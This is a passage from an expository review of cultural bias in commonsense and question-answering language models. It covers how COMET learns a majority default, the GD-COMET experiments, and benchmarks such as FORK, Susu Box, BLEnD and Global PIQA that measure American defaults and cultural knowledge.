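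Frequency also influences what newer OLMo models say about other subjects. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities, including people, places and products, in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. They asked OLMo-3.1-32B which of two entities was more popular. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts, but only 0.31 among the least-mentioned entities. The model could have learned real fame from the text, since famous things get more mentions and the counts have a correlation of 0.76 with visits to Wikipedia pages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that in a rerun of the first 1,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, the model's answers to questions such as which of two countries is larger already followed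 the frequency of the names.

None of these studies changed the training text. To show that frequency causes the difference, researchers would have to train the same model twice on corpora that differ only in how often they mention a culture. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a report on multilingual models, comes closest. It describes training a 4-billion-parameter model further on a 10-billion-token budget, with cultural and regional material added to the mix. Accuracy rose from 60.1% without this material to 64.0% with it on a Turkish exam, from 60.1% to 61.2% on an Indonesian one, and from 62.3% to 63.5% on a test covering many regions.

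The added material seems to have helped, but more mentions of Turkey and Indonesia may not be the only reason. The researchers had also selected web pages for quality, rewritten some of them and generated multiple-choice questions on cultural topics. The exams were multiple-choice too, so part of the gain may have come from practice with the format.

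## How COMET learns a single default, and where it fails

COMET inherits bias from both its pretraining text and its triples. Its training data does not identify whose customs a triple describes, so the model learns a mix of its writers' answers. In ordinary use, it returns only the most common one.

### From a triple to a line of text

For training, each triple becomes a line of text. For (PersonX goes to the mall, xIntent, to buy clothes), the line contains the words of the event, a few filler symbols, one symbol for xIntent, and "to buy clothes", in that order. The relation symbols were new to GPT, so it had to learn their meanings from the triples.

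Bosselut and colleagues trained the model to predict the tail one token at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token the worker wrote. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i. The tokens before it include the head and the relation, and the sum covers only the tokens of the tail. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the loss equals −log P(t | h, r), where P(t | h, r) is the probability of the whole tail t given the head h and the relation r. Reducing the loss therefore makes the worker's answer more probable.

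The training set had 710,000 triples from ATOMIC. The model processed 64 of them at a time for up to 50,000 steps, so it saw each triple four or five times at most.

COMET's training loss does not depend on where the worker lived or whether the answer is true elsewhere. If one worker writes "dial 911" and another writes "dial 999" for the same event, the model has to divide probability between two targets for the same input.

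### How 90% becomes 100%

Suppose that each answer belongs to a culture c, that of the worker who wrote it. The probability of a tail in the training data is then

P(t | h, r) = Σ P(c | h, r) × P(t | h, r, c)

with the sum taken over all cultures. The first factor is the share of answers to this question that came from culture c. The second is how often people from that culture give the tail t. The formula describes the data, and it holds whether or not the model has any internal notion of cultures. A user in Botswana needs the second factor for Botswana, but the triples teach COMET only the sum.

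Suppose that 90% of the answers about what PersonX needs to do before calling the police are "dial 911" and 10% give other numbers. If the model gives "dial 911" the probability *p*, and the other numbers count as a single answer, its average loss is −0.9 ln *p* − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, 0.33 if *p* is 0.9, and 0.47 if *p* is 0.99. The loss is lowest when *p* is exactly 0.9, so a model that learns well reproduces the workers' shares and still gives the other numbers 10% of the probability.

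The other numbers disappear when the model has to write an answer. The usual method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. After "dial", that token is "911" every time, so a 90% majority among the workers becomes 100% of the outputs. Even if only 40% of the answers were "dial 911" and twenty other countries' numbers had 3% each, greedy decoding would still return 911.

Unlike the example, ATOMIC keeps identical answers to a question only once, which raises the share of minority answers. If three workers answer each question and a tenth of all workers would give the same other number, 99.9% of such questions get at least one "dial 911" and 27.1% get at least one of the other number. The American number then makes up about 79% of the triples instead of 90%, which is still enough for greedy decoding to choose it. Workers can also give answers that are true everywhere,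 such as that PersonX needs to find a phone. If one of these is the most common answer, COMET's output will be harmless and nobody will notice that it has still learned 911 as the default number.

A reasonable defence of greedy decoding is that it gives the highest overall accuracy when nobody knows where the user is. If users live in the same places as the workers in the example, it is right for 90% of them, but its errors all fall on the other 10%. A model that picked its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would be right for about 82% of users, with errors in both groups.

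### Lists of answers

Beam search is a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial answers, extends each one, and returns a list. With a list of five, "dial 999" could come second. It could also be left out, because different wordings of one answer, such as "dial 911", "to call 911" and "call emergency services", might fill most of the list. Even if both numbers appear, neither is labelled with a country. A user in Gaborone would see 911 first and would have to know already that 999 is the right number.

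Longer lists also contain more answers that raters reject. Bosselut and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge the outputs for 100 events under several decoding methods, with these results.

| Method | Answers per question | Accepted, all relations | Accepted, what PersonX needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 77.5% | 85.6% |
| Beam search | 2 | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Beam search | 5 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
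| Beam search | 10 | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| Random choice among the 5 likeliest tokens | 5 | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Random choice among the 10 likeliest tokens | 10 | 43.6% | 38.2% |
| The workers' own answers in ATOMIC | Varies | 86.2% | 82.0% |

Part of the drop comes from how the test works. For the relations about other people, the right answer is often "none", and a beam search list can contain "none" only once, so everything else on the list counts as an error.

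In the last column, raters accepted more of COMET's single answers about what PersonX needs to do first than of the answers people had written. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it may also arise because the raters, who came from the same platform as the writers, prefer the most common answer.

A custom that only one worker mentioned still appears in ATOMIC, but COMET gives it a small probability, so greedy decoding never selects it.

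### What pretraining adds

To measure how much COMET's pretraining text matters, Bosselut and colleagues trained a version from random parameters instead of GPT's. The acceptance rate for lists of ten fell from 56.5% to 49.5%.

Their versions trained on ConceptNet show what kind of knowledge the pretraining text provides. The only training triple about mangoes states that they are used for salsa, which would be an odd description of the fruit to people in India. COMET still generated that a mango is a fruit, while the copy without pretraining generated that it is a spice. COMET also generated that a dove is a symbol of purity, although the only training triple about doves states that they can fly. Pretraining can supply cultural associations as well as facts, and the dove's link with purity is common in Christian writing.

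Da, Le Bras and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much COMET relies on pretraining text and how much on triples in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (2021). They trained a version of COMET based on T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on three triples for each of ATOMIC-2020's 23 relations, or 69 in all. Raters accepted an average of 75.7% of its answers over five runs with different triples, compared with 86.4% for the same model trained on the full graph.

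A model can learn what a relation means from sixty-nine triples, but so few triples can contain hardly any of the world's customs. If such a model wrote that people dial 911, it would almost certainly have learned the number from English text. In that case, replacing ATOMIC's workers with people from many countries would leave much of the American default in place.

This conclusion depends on the size of the model. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 40.1% with three triples per relation, compared with 72.5% after full training. Either GPT-2 XL got much more of its knowledge from the triples, or it needed many more triples to express what it had learned in pretraining. The COMET that Bhatia and Shwartz tested is built on BART, which has only about 0.4 billion parameters. Da and colleagues did not include BART in the experiment with three triples.

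They also compared a mid-sized T5's parameters before and after training on up to 300 triples per relation. The part that composes the output changed most, especially its attention layers, which determine how the model draws on other words. The feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge, changed little. This fits Hwang and colleagues' comparison of the triples to an interface, though training on a million triples could change the stored knowledge too.

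COMET also learns from pretraining to associate some words with places. If English text often links jollof rice with Nigeria, "PersonX eats jollof rice" may shift the model towards Nigerian answers even though the sentence doesn't mention a country. In the formula, the dish raises P(c | h, r) for Nigeria. "PersonX calls the police" contains no such clue, so the model defaults to the most common culture in the data.

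### A pancake and a bow

Bhatia and Shwartz's main example of COMET's cultural bias is the event "PersonX eats a dutch baby" (a Dutch baby is a large oven-baked pancake). They report that COMET predicted PersonX would then want to throw up and to "wash the baby", among other things. It described PersonX as greedy, disgusting and mean, and other people as sad or angry. Some of its other answers, such as that PersonX would feel full and satisfied, suit any meal, so the model had partly identified the event as being about food.

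The Dutch baby is an American dish, although Bhatia and Shwartz call it a German pancake and take the example as a sign that COMET lacks cultural awareness. It took its present form in the United States in the early twentieth century, and its name is often traced to a restaurant in Seattle, where researchers built ATOMIC. "Dutch" may be a corruption of *deutsch*, the German word for German. COMET should have known this dish if its problem were simply that it knew American customs better than others.

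The mistake is better evidence of a problem with word senses, like the one models have with *makloube*. "Baby" nearly always means an infant, and the pancake's name is much rarer. A model with this weakness would probably misread even more names from other countries, because they appear less often in its training data. This example can't show that, since the dish comes from the culture COMET is supposed to favour.

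In one of Bhatia and Shwartz's examples, somebody bows in South Korea, and the right answer to the question is that the bow is an apology. A bow there can also be a greeting or a thank-you, depending on the rest of the scene. COMET's inferences were generic and unrelated to apologising, and the question-answering system that used them chose a wrong answer. In two other scenes, a girl in Somalia wears henna, which suggests a marriage, and people at an Indian festival put their palms together as a greeting. Bhatia and Shwartz picked all three scenes to show what their own model gets right, so the scenes illustrate the errors but don't show how common those errors are.

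### Changing the text and keeping the triples

Bhatia and Shwartz built their own model, GD-COMET, by giving BART extra training on statements about different cultures and then training it on the ATOMIC-2020 triples with the same settings that Hwang and colleagues had used. The triples were unchanged, so any difference from ordinary COMET should come from the extra text or the additional training.

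The statements came from CANDLE, a collection that Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues built from C4 (*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, 2022). Their program searched C4's 8 billion sentences for names of countries, regions, religions and occupations. It kept general statements, such as that Germans like currywurst, and dropped personal ones, such as that the writer went to Germany to eat it. A language model then sorted the statements into topics. Of the 300 million sentences that mentioned a country, 13 million were general statements, and 769,000 of those were about food.

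Unlike ATOMIC's triples, CANDLE's statements are usually labeled with the culture they describe. For example, one is that henna is often part of a bride's make-up in South Asia. But CANDLE's rule against personal statements removes many sentences in which people describe their own habits, so a larger share of the remaining statements describe groups as a whole. Mechanical Turk workers judged 84% of a sample of the geographic statements at least partly plausible, but only 61% at least partly distinctive of the place. Statements such as "German beer is good" were more likely to be judged plausible than distinctive.

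Bhatia and Shwartz describe CANDLE as covering 386 cultures. Nguyen and colleagues count these as 272 places (including US states), 14 religions and 100 occupations. GD-COMET trained on 770,000 of CANDLE's 1.1 million statements. Only 681,793 of the 1.1 million are about places, so at least 88,000 of the training statements must have been about religions or occupations. The statements about occupations include that lawyers wear suits to look professional and that firefighters use ladders.

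The 770,000 statements were those that averaged above 0.5 on four measures: how often the statement occurs, how much it differs from statements about other groups, what proportion of its words are nouns, and how clearly it belongs to its topic. This selection favours specific statements about culture but doesn't guarantee them, because a statement that is frequent and full of nouns can pass even if it isn't very distinctive.

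BART then trained on this text for up to 50 rounds, with tasks such as filling in missing words and putting sentences back in order. One of CANDLE's sentences defines a Dutch baby as a German pancake that is baked instead of fried, so GD-COMET may well have been trained on the definition before it was given the example. Its answers for PersonX are a full stomach, a full belly and a wish for a snack. It had learned that a Dutch baby is food, but none of these answers is specific to pancakes.

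### Ratings from five countries

To compare the two models, Bhatia and Shwartz wrote 20 sentences for each of five countries, using templates such as "PersonX eats [a dish] in [a country]". For each sentence, each model gave five answers for each of 34 relations, or 3,400 answers per country. Two graduate students from each country rated the answers from 0 to 3, and their average ratings are below.

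| Country | Cultural relevance, COMET / GD-COMET | Avoiding stereotypes, COMET / GD-COMET | Suitable language, COMET / GD-COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.32 / 2.62 | 2.16 / 2.54 | 2.65 / 2.73 |
| South Korea | 1.93 / 2.13 | 1.86 / 1.92 | 2.32 / 2.35 |
| Nigeria | 1.97 / 2.25 | 1.98 / 1.92 | 2.27 / 2.35 |
| Iran | 2.09 / 2.27 | 2.31 / 2.38 | 2.42 / 2.58 |
| Indonesia | 2.28 / 2.43 | 2.36 / 2.46 | 2.55 / 2.58 |

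Cultural relevance, which includes factual accuracy, rose in every country, by an average of 0.22 points. Bhatia and Shwartz describe GD-COMET as consistently better, but its score for avoiding stereotypes fell slightly in Nigeria. Changes in that score were small in every country except India.

The raters in each country agreed with each other fairly well, but two students can't represent Nigeria or India. Bhatia and Shwartz don't report a significance test or say whether the students knew which model had written each answer. The sentences cover the same topics as CANDLE. If the dishes and festivals came from CANDLE too, GD-COMET had an advantage on these sentences that it might not have on others.

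The ratings also can't show whether GD-COMET has a different cultural default, because every template names the country. Ordinary COMET did reasonably well with the country named, scoring around 2 out of 3. Both models might still write "dial 911" when a sentence names no country.

### Questions about scenes from films

The second test uses GD-VCR, a set of 886 multiple-choice questions about 328 images, mostly from films and television series. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) built it in *Broaden the Vision* to test how well models trained on Western films understand scenes from elsewhere. Annotators chose images showing something typical of their region, such as a wedding or a festival. Others who knew the region wrote questions and their correct answers in English. A question stayed in the set if at least two of three people from the region approved it.

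A program chose the three wrong answers for each question from the right answers in VCR, an older dataset based mainly on Western films. This could have made the right answer easier to spot for some regions than for others. But a model given only the text scored about equally low in every region, with 37.1% on Western questions and 35.5% on East Asian ones, so the wording alone doesn't explain the much larger regional gaps when models are also given the images.

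Bhatia and Shwartz added COMET's or GD-COMET's inferences to a system that answers questions about images. A separate program describes the image, and the system passes the main phrases of that description and the name of the country to the commonsense model. The system then selects the inferences most similar to the question, condenses them into a single token, and uses that token and the image to score each answer. The following figures are averages of three training runs, except the human scores, which come from Yin and colleagues.

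| Region of the image | Questions | No commonsense model | COMET | GD-COMET | People in Britain and the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 275 | 65.3% | 66.8% | 69.9% | 91.2% |
| South Asia | 221 | 64.9% | 64.3% | 68.2% | 93.0% |
| Africa | 108 | 58.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% | 87.9% |
| East Asia | 282 | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.1% | 83.1% |
| All | 886 | 58.6% | 59.6% | 63.5% | 88.8% |

COMET added only one percentage point to overall accuracy, and accuracy on South Asian and African images fell slightly. GD-COMET added another 3.9 points. This gain is fairly reliable, because the worst of GD-COMET's three runs (62.6%) was better than the best of COMET's (59.8%).

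It is less clear that GD-COMET reduced the bias. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on Western images and 3.4 points on East Asian ones, so the gap between the two regions narrowed only from 17.1 points to 16.9. If COMET's weakness were mainly ignorance of non-Western customs, cultural statements should have helped much more with non-Western images.

The average gap between the West and Africa did shrink, from 9.1 points with COMET to 5.1 with GD-COMET. That result is based on 108 questions on 40 images, most of them from East Africa, so a single question is worth almost a point. The gap also varied a great deal between training runs. In Bhatia and Shwartz's figures for each run, COMET's gap was 11.7, 11.7 and 3.8 points, and GD-COMET's was 2.8, 4.8 and 7.8. COMET's best run therefore had a smaller gap than two of GD-COMET's three runs.

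The questions may not be equally difficult either. People did 8 points worse on East Asian images than on Western ones, about half the gap that remained with GD-COMET. They all lived in Britain or the United States, so they may have known less about East Asia, but they did best on South Asian images. Yin and colleagues tested people on only 40 questions per region, so part of the difference could be chance.

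Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the images. GD-COMET changes only the text the system receives, while the part that interprets the picture still learned from Western films. During training, the country label was always "North America", so the system was never trained to use any other. Yin and colleagues found that an earlier image model, VisualBERT, had large gaps on weddings, religion and festivals, and almost none on parties, restaurants and students. That pattern suggests that customs matter, but a wedding in red also looks different from one in white, and a model may fail to recognise either the clothes or what they mean.

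### Text or workers?

The experiment gives some evidence that pretraining text causes part of COMET's weakness, because Bhatia and Shwartz got better answers by changing the text and keeping the same triples. The result is stronger because the model trained on the American triples last, which could have erased what it had learned from CANDLE. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar gain in GPT-3, which needs no ATOMIC triples to answer questions. On 500 quiz questions about culture, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.4% when they put two relevant CANDLE statements before each question. When they used statements that GPT-3 had written itself, its accuracy fell to 75.4%.

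The extra statements gave BART more cultural knowledge, but also a great deal of practice with short general sentences about food, clothes and ceremonies. That practice could help with a scene at an American wedding, and might be why accuracy on Western images rose so much. To rule this out, Bhatia and Shwartz would have needed to train a third model for as long on 770,000 general statements unrelated to particular cultures.

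BART was also trained on the cultural statements without ATOMIC-2020. The system scored 52.7% with this model's inferences, which was worse than with none. BART had not learned what the relations meant and so could hardly produce useful inferences, which means the low score isn't evidence that the statements were harmful. It does show that GD-COMET's gain also depended on the ATOMIC-2020 triples. Those triples came from workers who were probably mostly American, and the model learned from them how to express what it had learned about Korea and Somalia.

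The experiment can't measure the workers' share of the bias, because the workers were the same for both models. A full comparison would train both ordinary BART and BART with the cultural statements on each of two graphs, ATOMIC-2020 and an equally large one written by people from many countries, for a total of four models. Bhatia and Shwartz built the two that use ATOMIC-2020 and decided against collecting a new graph. A 15-point gain in accuracy from such a graph would suggest that the text, which accounted for 3.9 points, is a minor part of the problem, while a one-point gain would suggest that it is the main part.

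### Adding the missing field

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) specified the country from the start. They asked GPT-4o for if-then statements like ATOMIC's about everyday life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, and stored the results separately for each country. In terms of the formula, they asked directly for P(t | h, r, c), so answers from different countries no longer had to share one probability distribution.

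Removing duplicates and badly formed entries left about 37,000 statements in English and 17,000 in the countries' other languages. Two native speakers per country judged samples. The raters considered 96.6% of the English statements about England correct, compared with between 81.0% and 89.2% for the other four countries. Different people judged each country, so some of the difference may come from stricter raters. If the difference is real, naming the country kept one culture's answers from displacing another's, but GPT-4o's statements were still less accurate for some cultures.

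The statements in local languages were mostly worse than the English ones. Only 13.4% of the Arabic statements described something specific to Egypt, compared with 56.9% of the English ones. The Indonesian statements were slightly more often specific to the country than the English ones (42.1% against 40.0%), but fewer were correct. Tonga and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was trained on too little text in these languages.

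A graph of this kind doesn't show whether text or workers caused COMET's bias, since it replaces the workers with a far larger language model. It also helps only if a program can select the right country's statements.

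## How question-answering models treat American and other customs

COMET writes its answers freely, so somebody has to judge each one. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, and researchers can ask the same question with and without naming a country. Comparing the model's answers helps show whether it doesn't know a custom or assumes a different one. FORK, the set of 184 food questions for which Palta and Rudinger devised their two tests of bias, works this way.

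### Three ways to ask about soup

One of FORK's underspecified questions is "While eating, when does one drink soup?" The options are before the main dish, which is the American custom, and after it, which is the Chinese one. The options stay the same in an implicit version, which asks about Cantonese seafood soup, and an explicit version, which adds "in China" or "in the United States".

Every question pairs an American option with one from another country. The questions cover eating utensils, tipping and other dining customs. Palta wrote them by hand from web searches, blogs and travel guides, often reusing a sentence with a different dish or city. Thirty-one questions are underspecified, 70 are implicit and 83 are explicit. Of the 153 implicit and explicit questions, 66 are about China, 28 about Japan, 27 about the United States, 17 about India and 15 about seven other countries.

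The seven models in the test are versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which score the options instead of writing an answer. Such models need further training to handle multiple-choice questions, so Palta and Rudinger fine-tuned them on CommonsenseQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote from ConceptNet.

| Model | American option chosen, no culture indicated | Accuracy with culture implied, US / other | Accuracy with country named, US / other |
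|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 71% | 50% / 54% | 69% / 39% |
| BERT-large | 84% | 71% / 27% | 92% / 34% |
| RoBERTa-base | 55% | 64% / 48% | 38% / 64% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90% | 79% / 30% | 100% / 23% |
| DistilBERT | 48% | 29% / 54% | 69% / 54% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 71% | 43% / 48% | 77% / 61% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 71% | 64% / 50% | 77% / 60% |

### Worse than guessing

RoBERTa-large answered only 16 of the 70 explicit questions about other countries correctly. A model that knew nothing about food customs would get about 35 right by guessing, and rarely fewer than 27. The one wrong option was always the American custom, so RoBERTa-large chose that custom 54 times even though the questions named other countries. It must have been biased toward the American option, and naming another country did not overcome that bias.

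The same preference may explain RoBERTa-large's perfect score on the American questions. A model that always picked the American option would score 100% on these and 0% on the others. A better measure of whether a model uses the country's name is how much more often it picks the American option when the question names the United States than when it names another country. RoBERTa-large picked the American option 100% of the time when the question named the United States and 77% of the time when it named another country, a difference of 23 points. DeBERTa-v3-base had a difference of 38 points, so it made more use of the name despite its lower score on American questions. RoBERTa-base had a difference of only 3 points and mostly picked the foreign option for every country, including the United States. These comparisons are rough, because the American and foreign questions differ in more than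 the country they name.

Palta and Rudinger consider English text written for American readers a likely source of the bias. FORK can't separate the influence of this text from that of crowdworkers, because every model tested was trained on both web text and CommonsenseQA. Researchers could separate the two by fine-tuning the same models on questions written by people in several countries and running FORK again.

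Training data alone doesn't determine how strongly a model defaults to American customs. The two RoBERTa models learned from the same text and the same CommonsenseQA questions, but the smaller one chose the American option 55% of the time and the larger one 90%. The larger model may have learned the majority's customs more thoroughly, and the larger BERT also chose the American option more often than the smaller one. But the two DeBERTa models chose it equally often, and with only one result for each model, some of the variation could come from chance in training.

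### Thirteen American questions

Only 13 of the explicit questions are about the United States, so each one changes a model's accuracy on American questions by almost 8 percentage points. Palta and Rudinger report significant results for five of the seven models on underspecified questions, five on implicit questions and all seven on explicit ones. The last result is hard to reproduce from their figures. A simple comparison of each model's accuracy on the 13 American questions with its accuracy on the other 70 shows a clear difference for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, a borderline one for BERT-base, and one small enough to be chance for the other four. Reused sentences weaken the statistics further, because a model that gets one version of a question wrong will probably get the next one wrong too.

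Some of the labels are doubtful as well. The two Indian annotators disagreed about tipping, so a model could lose points for an answer that is right in parts of India. The questions about China are more reliable, because the two Chinese annotators gave the same answer to 97% of them. RoBERTa-large got 16% of the explicit questions about China right, and BERT-large got only 8% (two out of 25). FORK is therefore strong evidence that those two models default to American customs, and weaker evidence about the others.

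### Piggy banks and susu boxes

*Susu Box or Piggy Bank* applied the same idea to Ghana and the United States, with far more people. Its researchers took questions from CommonsenseQA and two other benchmarks and wrote three versions of each. A question about where to keep coins mentions pennies in the American version, pesewas in the Ghanaian version and neither in the unspecified one. They recruited 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers, who wrote right and wrong answers, rated how likely each answer was, and then chose the best option for their own country. The four options for each question are a highly rated answer and an implausible one from each country. For the coins, these are a piggy bank, a susu box (a Ghanaian savings box), a wishing well and an *asanka* (a clay grinding bowl). The final set has 175 questions in three versions, or 525 in all.

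When the question didn't indicate a country, Llama3-70B chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23%. When the researchers hid the questions and showed only the options, the model chose each country's answer about 42% of the time, so the wording of the American answers alone did not explain the preference. One possible reason for it is that Llama3-70B's training data included the original benchmark questions with their American answers.

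When a country was indicated, the model correctly answered 77% of the American questions and 60% of the Ghanaian ones. Most of its mistakes on the Ghanaian questions were American answers, which it chose 33% of the time, compared with 7% for the two implausible options together. When the researchers removed the American options, it chose the right Ghanaian answer 88% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The model could usually distinguish plausible from implausible answers about Ghana, but it often chose an American answer if one was available.

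One question is about how Kojo can make Bronya (Christmas) more magical for his family. Kojo is a common Ghanaian name, and Ghanaians in the survey associated Bronya with plenty of food, drink and games. Five of the seven models whose answers the researchers published chose decorating a tree, the house and the front porch as the answer.

Another version of the test gave the models only the two right answers, one from each country. The table shows how often each model chose the American one.

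| Model | No country indicated | United States indicated | Ghana indicated | Difference between US and Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 63% | 61% | 58% | 3 points |
| BERT-base | 59% | 59% | 53% | 6 points |
| Llama2-7B | 49% | 63% | 51% | 12 points |
| Llama2-13B | 65% | 69% | 42% | 27 points |
| Gemma-7B | 60% | 70% | 41% | 29 points |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 44% | 31 points |
| Llama2-70B | 63% | 75% | 34% | 41 points |
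| Llama3-70B | 74% | 82% | 33% | 49 points |

All three columns use the same 175 situations, so they allow a cleaner comparison than FORK does. RoBERTa-base's answers hardly changed with the country, just as in FORK, while Llama3-70B's changed a lot. Yet Llama3-70B also had the strongest American default when no country was indicated. If the default came only from a lack of knowledge about Ghanaian customs, it should have been weaker in models with more of that knowledge. It wasn't, which suggests that the default and the lack of knowledge are at least partly separate problems.

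The researchers chose questions on which they expected Ghanaians to disagree with the official answer, so the percentages don't measure how often models go wrong about Ghana in ordinary use. The gap also varies by subject. Llama3-70B scored 84% on American housing and 42% on Ghanaian housing, but 78% for both countries on geography. These results come from only 19 housing questions and nine geography questions.

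### Iran, Kenya and the freezing of water

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately eight models completed statements about five countries. Each country had 125 statements that named it, such as one about which side of a car the driver sits on in China. GPT-4 was right 81% of the time about the United States, 85% about China, 81% about India, 53% about Kenya and 44% about Iran. Guessing would give about 25%.

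GPT-4 did as well on India as on the United States and slightly better on China, so the divide is not between the United States and everywhere else. Shen and colleagues attribute the low scores for Iran and Kenya to those countries' small share of training text. Stronger models did not always do better on Iran, where GPT-3.5 scored 51% and Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model, scored 53%. The 125 statements cover only 16 subjects, though, so a model that is wrong about one subject could lose many points.

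The same researchers also took 1,000 general statements that are true everywhere, such as that water freezes into ice when cooled, and asked models whether each was true or false in a particular country. GPT-4's accuracy was 87% or 88% for all five countries. Llama2-13B labeled 54% of the statements true for the United States but only 42% to 46% for the other four countries. Llama2-7B labeled 43% true for the United States and 26% to 32% for the others. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a model replies that ice is denser than water in China.

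Naming a country can therefore make a model doubt things it would otherwise accept. The effect doesn't always favour the United States, since GPT-3.5 accepted 72% of the statements for Iran and 63% for the United States. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because asking whether water freezes in Kenya suggests that it might not. The experiment had no version without a country, so it can't show whether naming the United States also changed the answers.

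Shen and colleagues then asked the models in which of the five countries a universal statement was most likely to be true. A perfect model would decline to choose or spread its answers evenly. Across all the models, the United States was chosen 6.8 times as often as Kenya and 2.7 times as often as the runner-up. GPT-4 had consistently identified the statements as true in Iran on the previous task, but when given a choice of countries it defaulted to the United States, choosing it 59% of the time and Iran 1%.

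### What current models know when the country is named

By 2026, the best models could correctly answer nearly all multiple-choice questions about everyday life in a named country. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used an enlarged version of the *BLEnD* question set. Five or more local people in each place supplied the answers. Each multiple-choice question names a country or region and offers four options, each from a different place. On 14 newly added places, the best team averaged 94.8%. GPT-4.1, with simple instructions and no other help, averaged 92.7%, with scores ranging from 85% for Morocco to 99% for Bulgaria.

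The same models did much worse when they had to write a short answer. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5%, as did the best team's system, which gave GPT-5.2 a searchable store of cultural facts. On questions in English, GPT-4.1 scored 85% for Singapore, 72% for Australia, 47% for Sri Lanka and 43% for Morocco. Short answers are harder because the model has to produce the Moroccan answer itself, rather than just recognise it among four options.

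These scores are low partly because of how the answers are marked. A program counts an answer as right only if it matches one that local people gave, apart from small differences in word form. When one team had people check its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 points higher than the program did. Scores on the older parts of *BLEnD*, which have been public since 2024, could instead be too high. Two teams had perfect scores on the questions about mainland China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some models had trained on those questions. The figures above mostly avoid this problem because they come from the new places, although many of the questions are adapted from the old ones.

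*Global PIQA* (2025) tests knowledge in the languages people speak at home. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed, and the main part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. About 60% of the questions involve local food, customs or other cultural details. Each question has two options, as in FORK. The 2026 edition tested closed models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of the closed models averaged over 90%. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9%.

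Averages over so many languages hide some poor results. The best score was only 59% for Burushaski, spoken in northern Pakistan, 63% for Meitei in India and 65% for Ekpeye in Nigeria, where guessing gives 50%. A model may fail such a question because it can't read the language well, but this isn't always the reason. In Lingala, a Central African language, the best model scored 92% on translated questions that had little to do with culture and 72% on the local ones, even though the translated questions are harder to guess, with four options instead of two. The researchers warn that the local questions are harder in some languages than in others.

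High scores for a country can also hide poor results for its regions. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalMenuBench*, tested models on photographs and recipes from a Chinese cooking website. Leading models scored 94% to 97% on standard multiple-choice tasks, such as matching a dish to its ingredients. Eight models scored only 38% to 56% when asked which of four regional cuisines a Chinese dish came from, while a majority vote of human annotators scored 69%. Average accuracy across the models and settings in a follow-up analysis was 78% for Sichuan dishes, which are often bright red with chilli oil, and 19% for Anhui dishes, which lack such an obvious sign.

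Most of this failure seems to come from difficulty with the pictures, not a lack of knowledge about Chinese food. When Zeng and colleagues removed the photographs and gave three models only the names of the dishes, their scores rose to between 67% and 70%, close to the human result, though a name often reveals more than a photograph. The test can't show whether models default to American customs, because every option is Chinese. But it suggests that a model that scores 95% on "Chinese food" won't necessarily score 95% on the food of Anhui.

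Models also make errors about social norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how people in 90 named societies would rate everyday behaviour. The models predicted smaller differences between societies than surveys had found. Asking in the local language restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, but made the predictions for each society only slightly more accurate.

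### What they assume when no country is named

Fewer studies test which customs models assume when no country is named, and most of them use smaller open-weight models. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on social norms by Arif and colleagues. Advice from three such models matched the norms of English-speaking countries far more often than those of other countries until the researchers named the country. The results were quite different when the models chose between two options, again with no country named.

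| Model family | Anglophone advantage, free answers | Anglophone advantage, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Gemma | 26.3 points | −1.4 points |
| Qwen | 23.6 points | 11.2 points |

The Gemma model had the largest Anglophone default of any model when it wrote its own advice, but a multiple-choice test would have found none. Tests like FORK may therefore miss much of the bias that chatbot users would meet. Arif and colleagues also tried describing the values of the people involved without saying where they lived. This barely narrowed the gap, which stayed between 20 and 22 points. It fell to between 6 and 7 points only when they added the country.

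Other studies also find that models have a default culture, but it is not always American. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that when no country was specified, 33.1% of Gemma-2-9B's answers were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. *CulTrace* (2025), which looks for signs of a culture in a model's internal states, found that a small Gemma model tended to default to the United States and a small Llama model to Japan. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), writing about time with no culture specified was closer to the American version than to the Indian or Brazilian one, but writing about success was closer to the Japanese version than to the American one. Time and success are abstract subjects, so this last result may not apply to customs such as breakfast or tipping.

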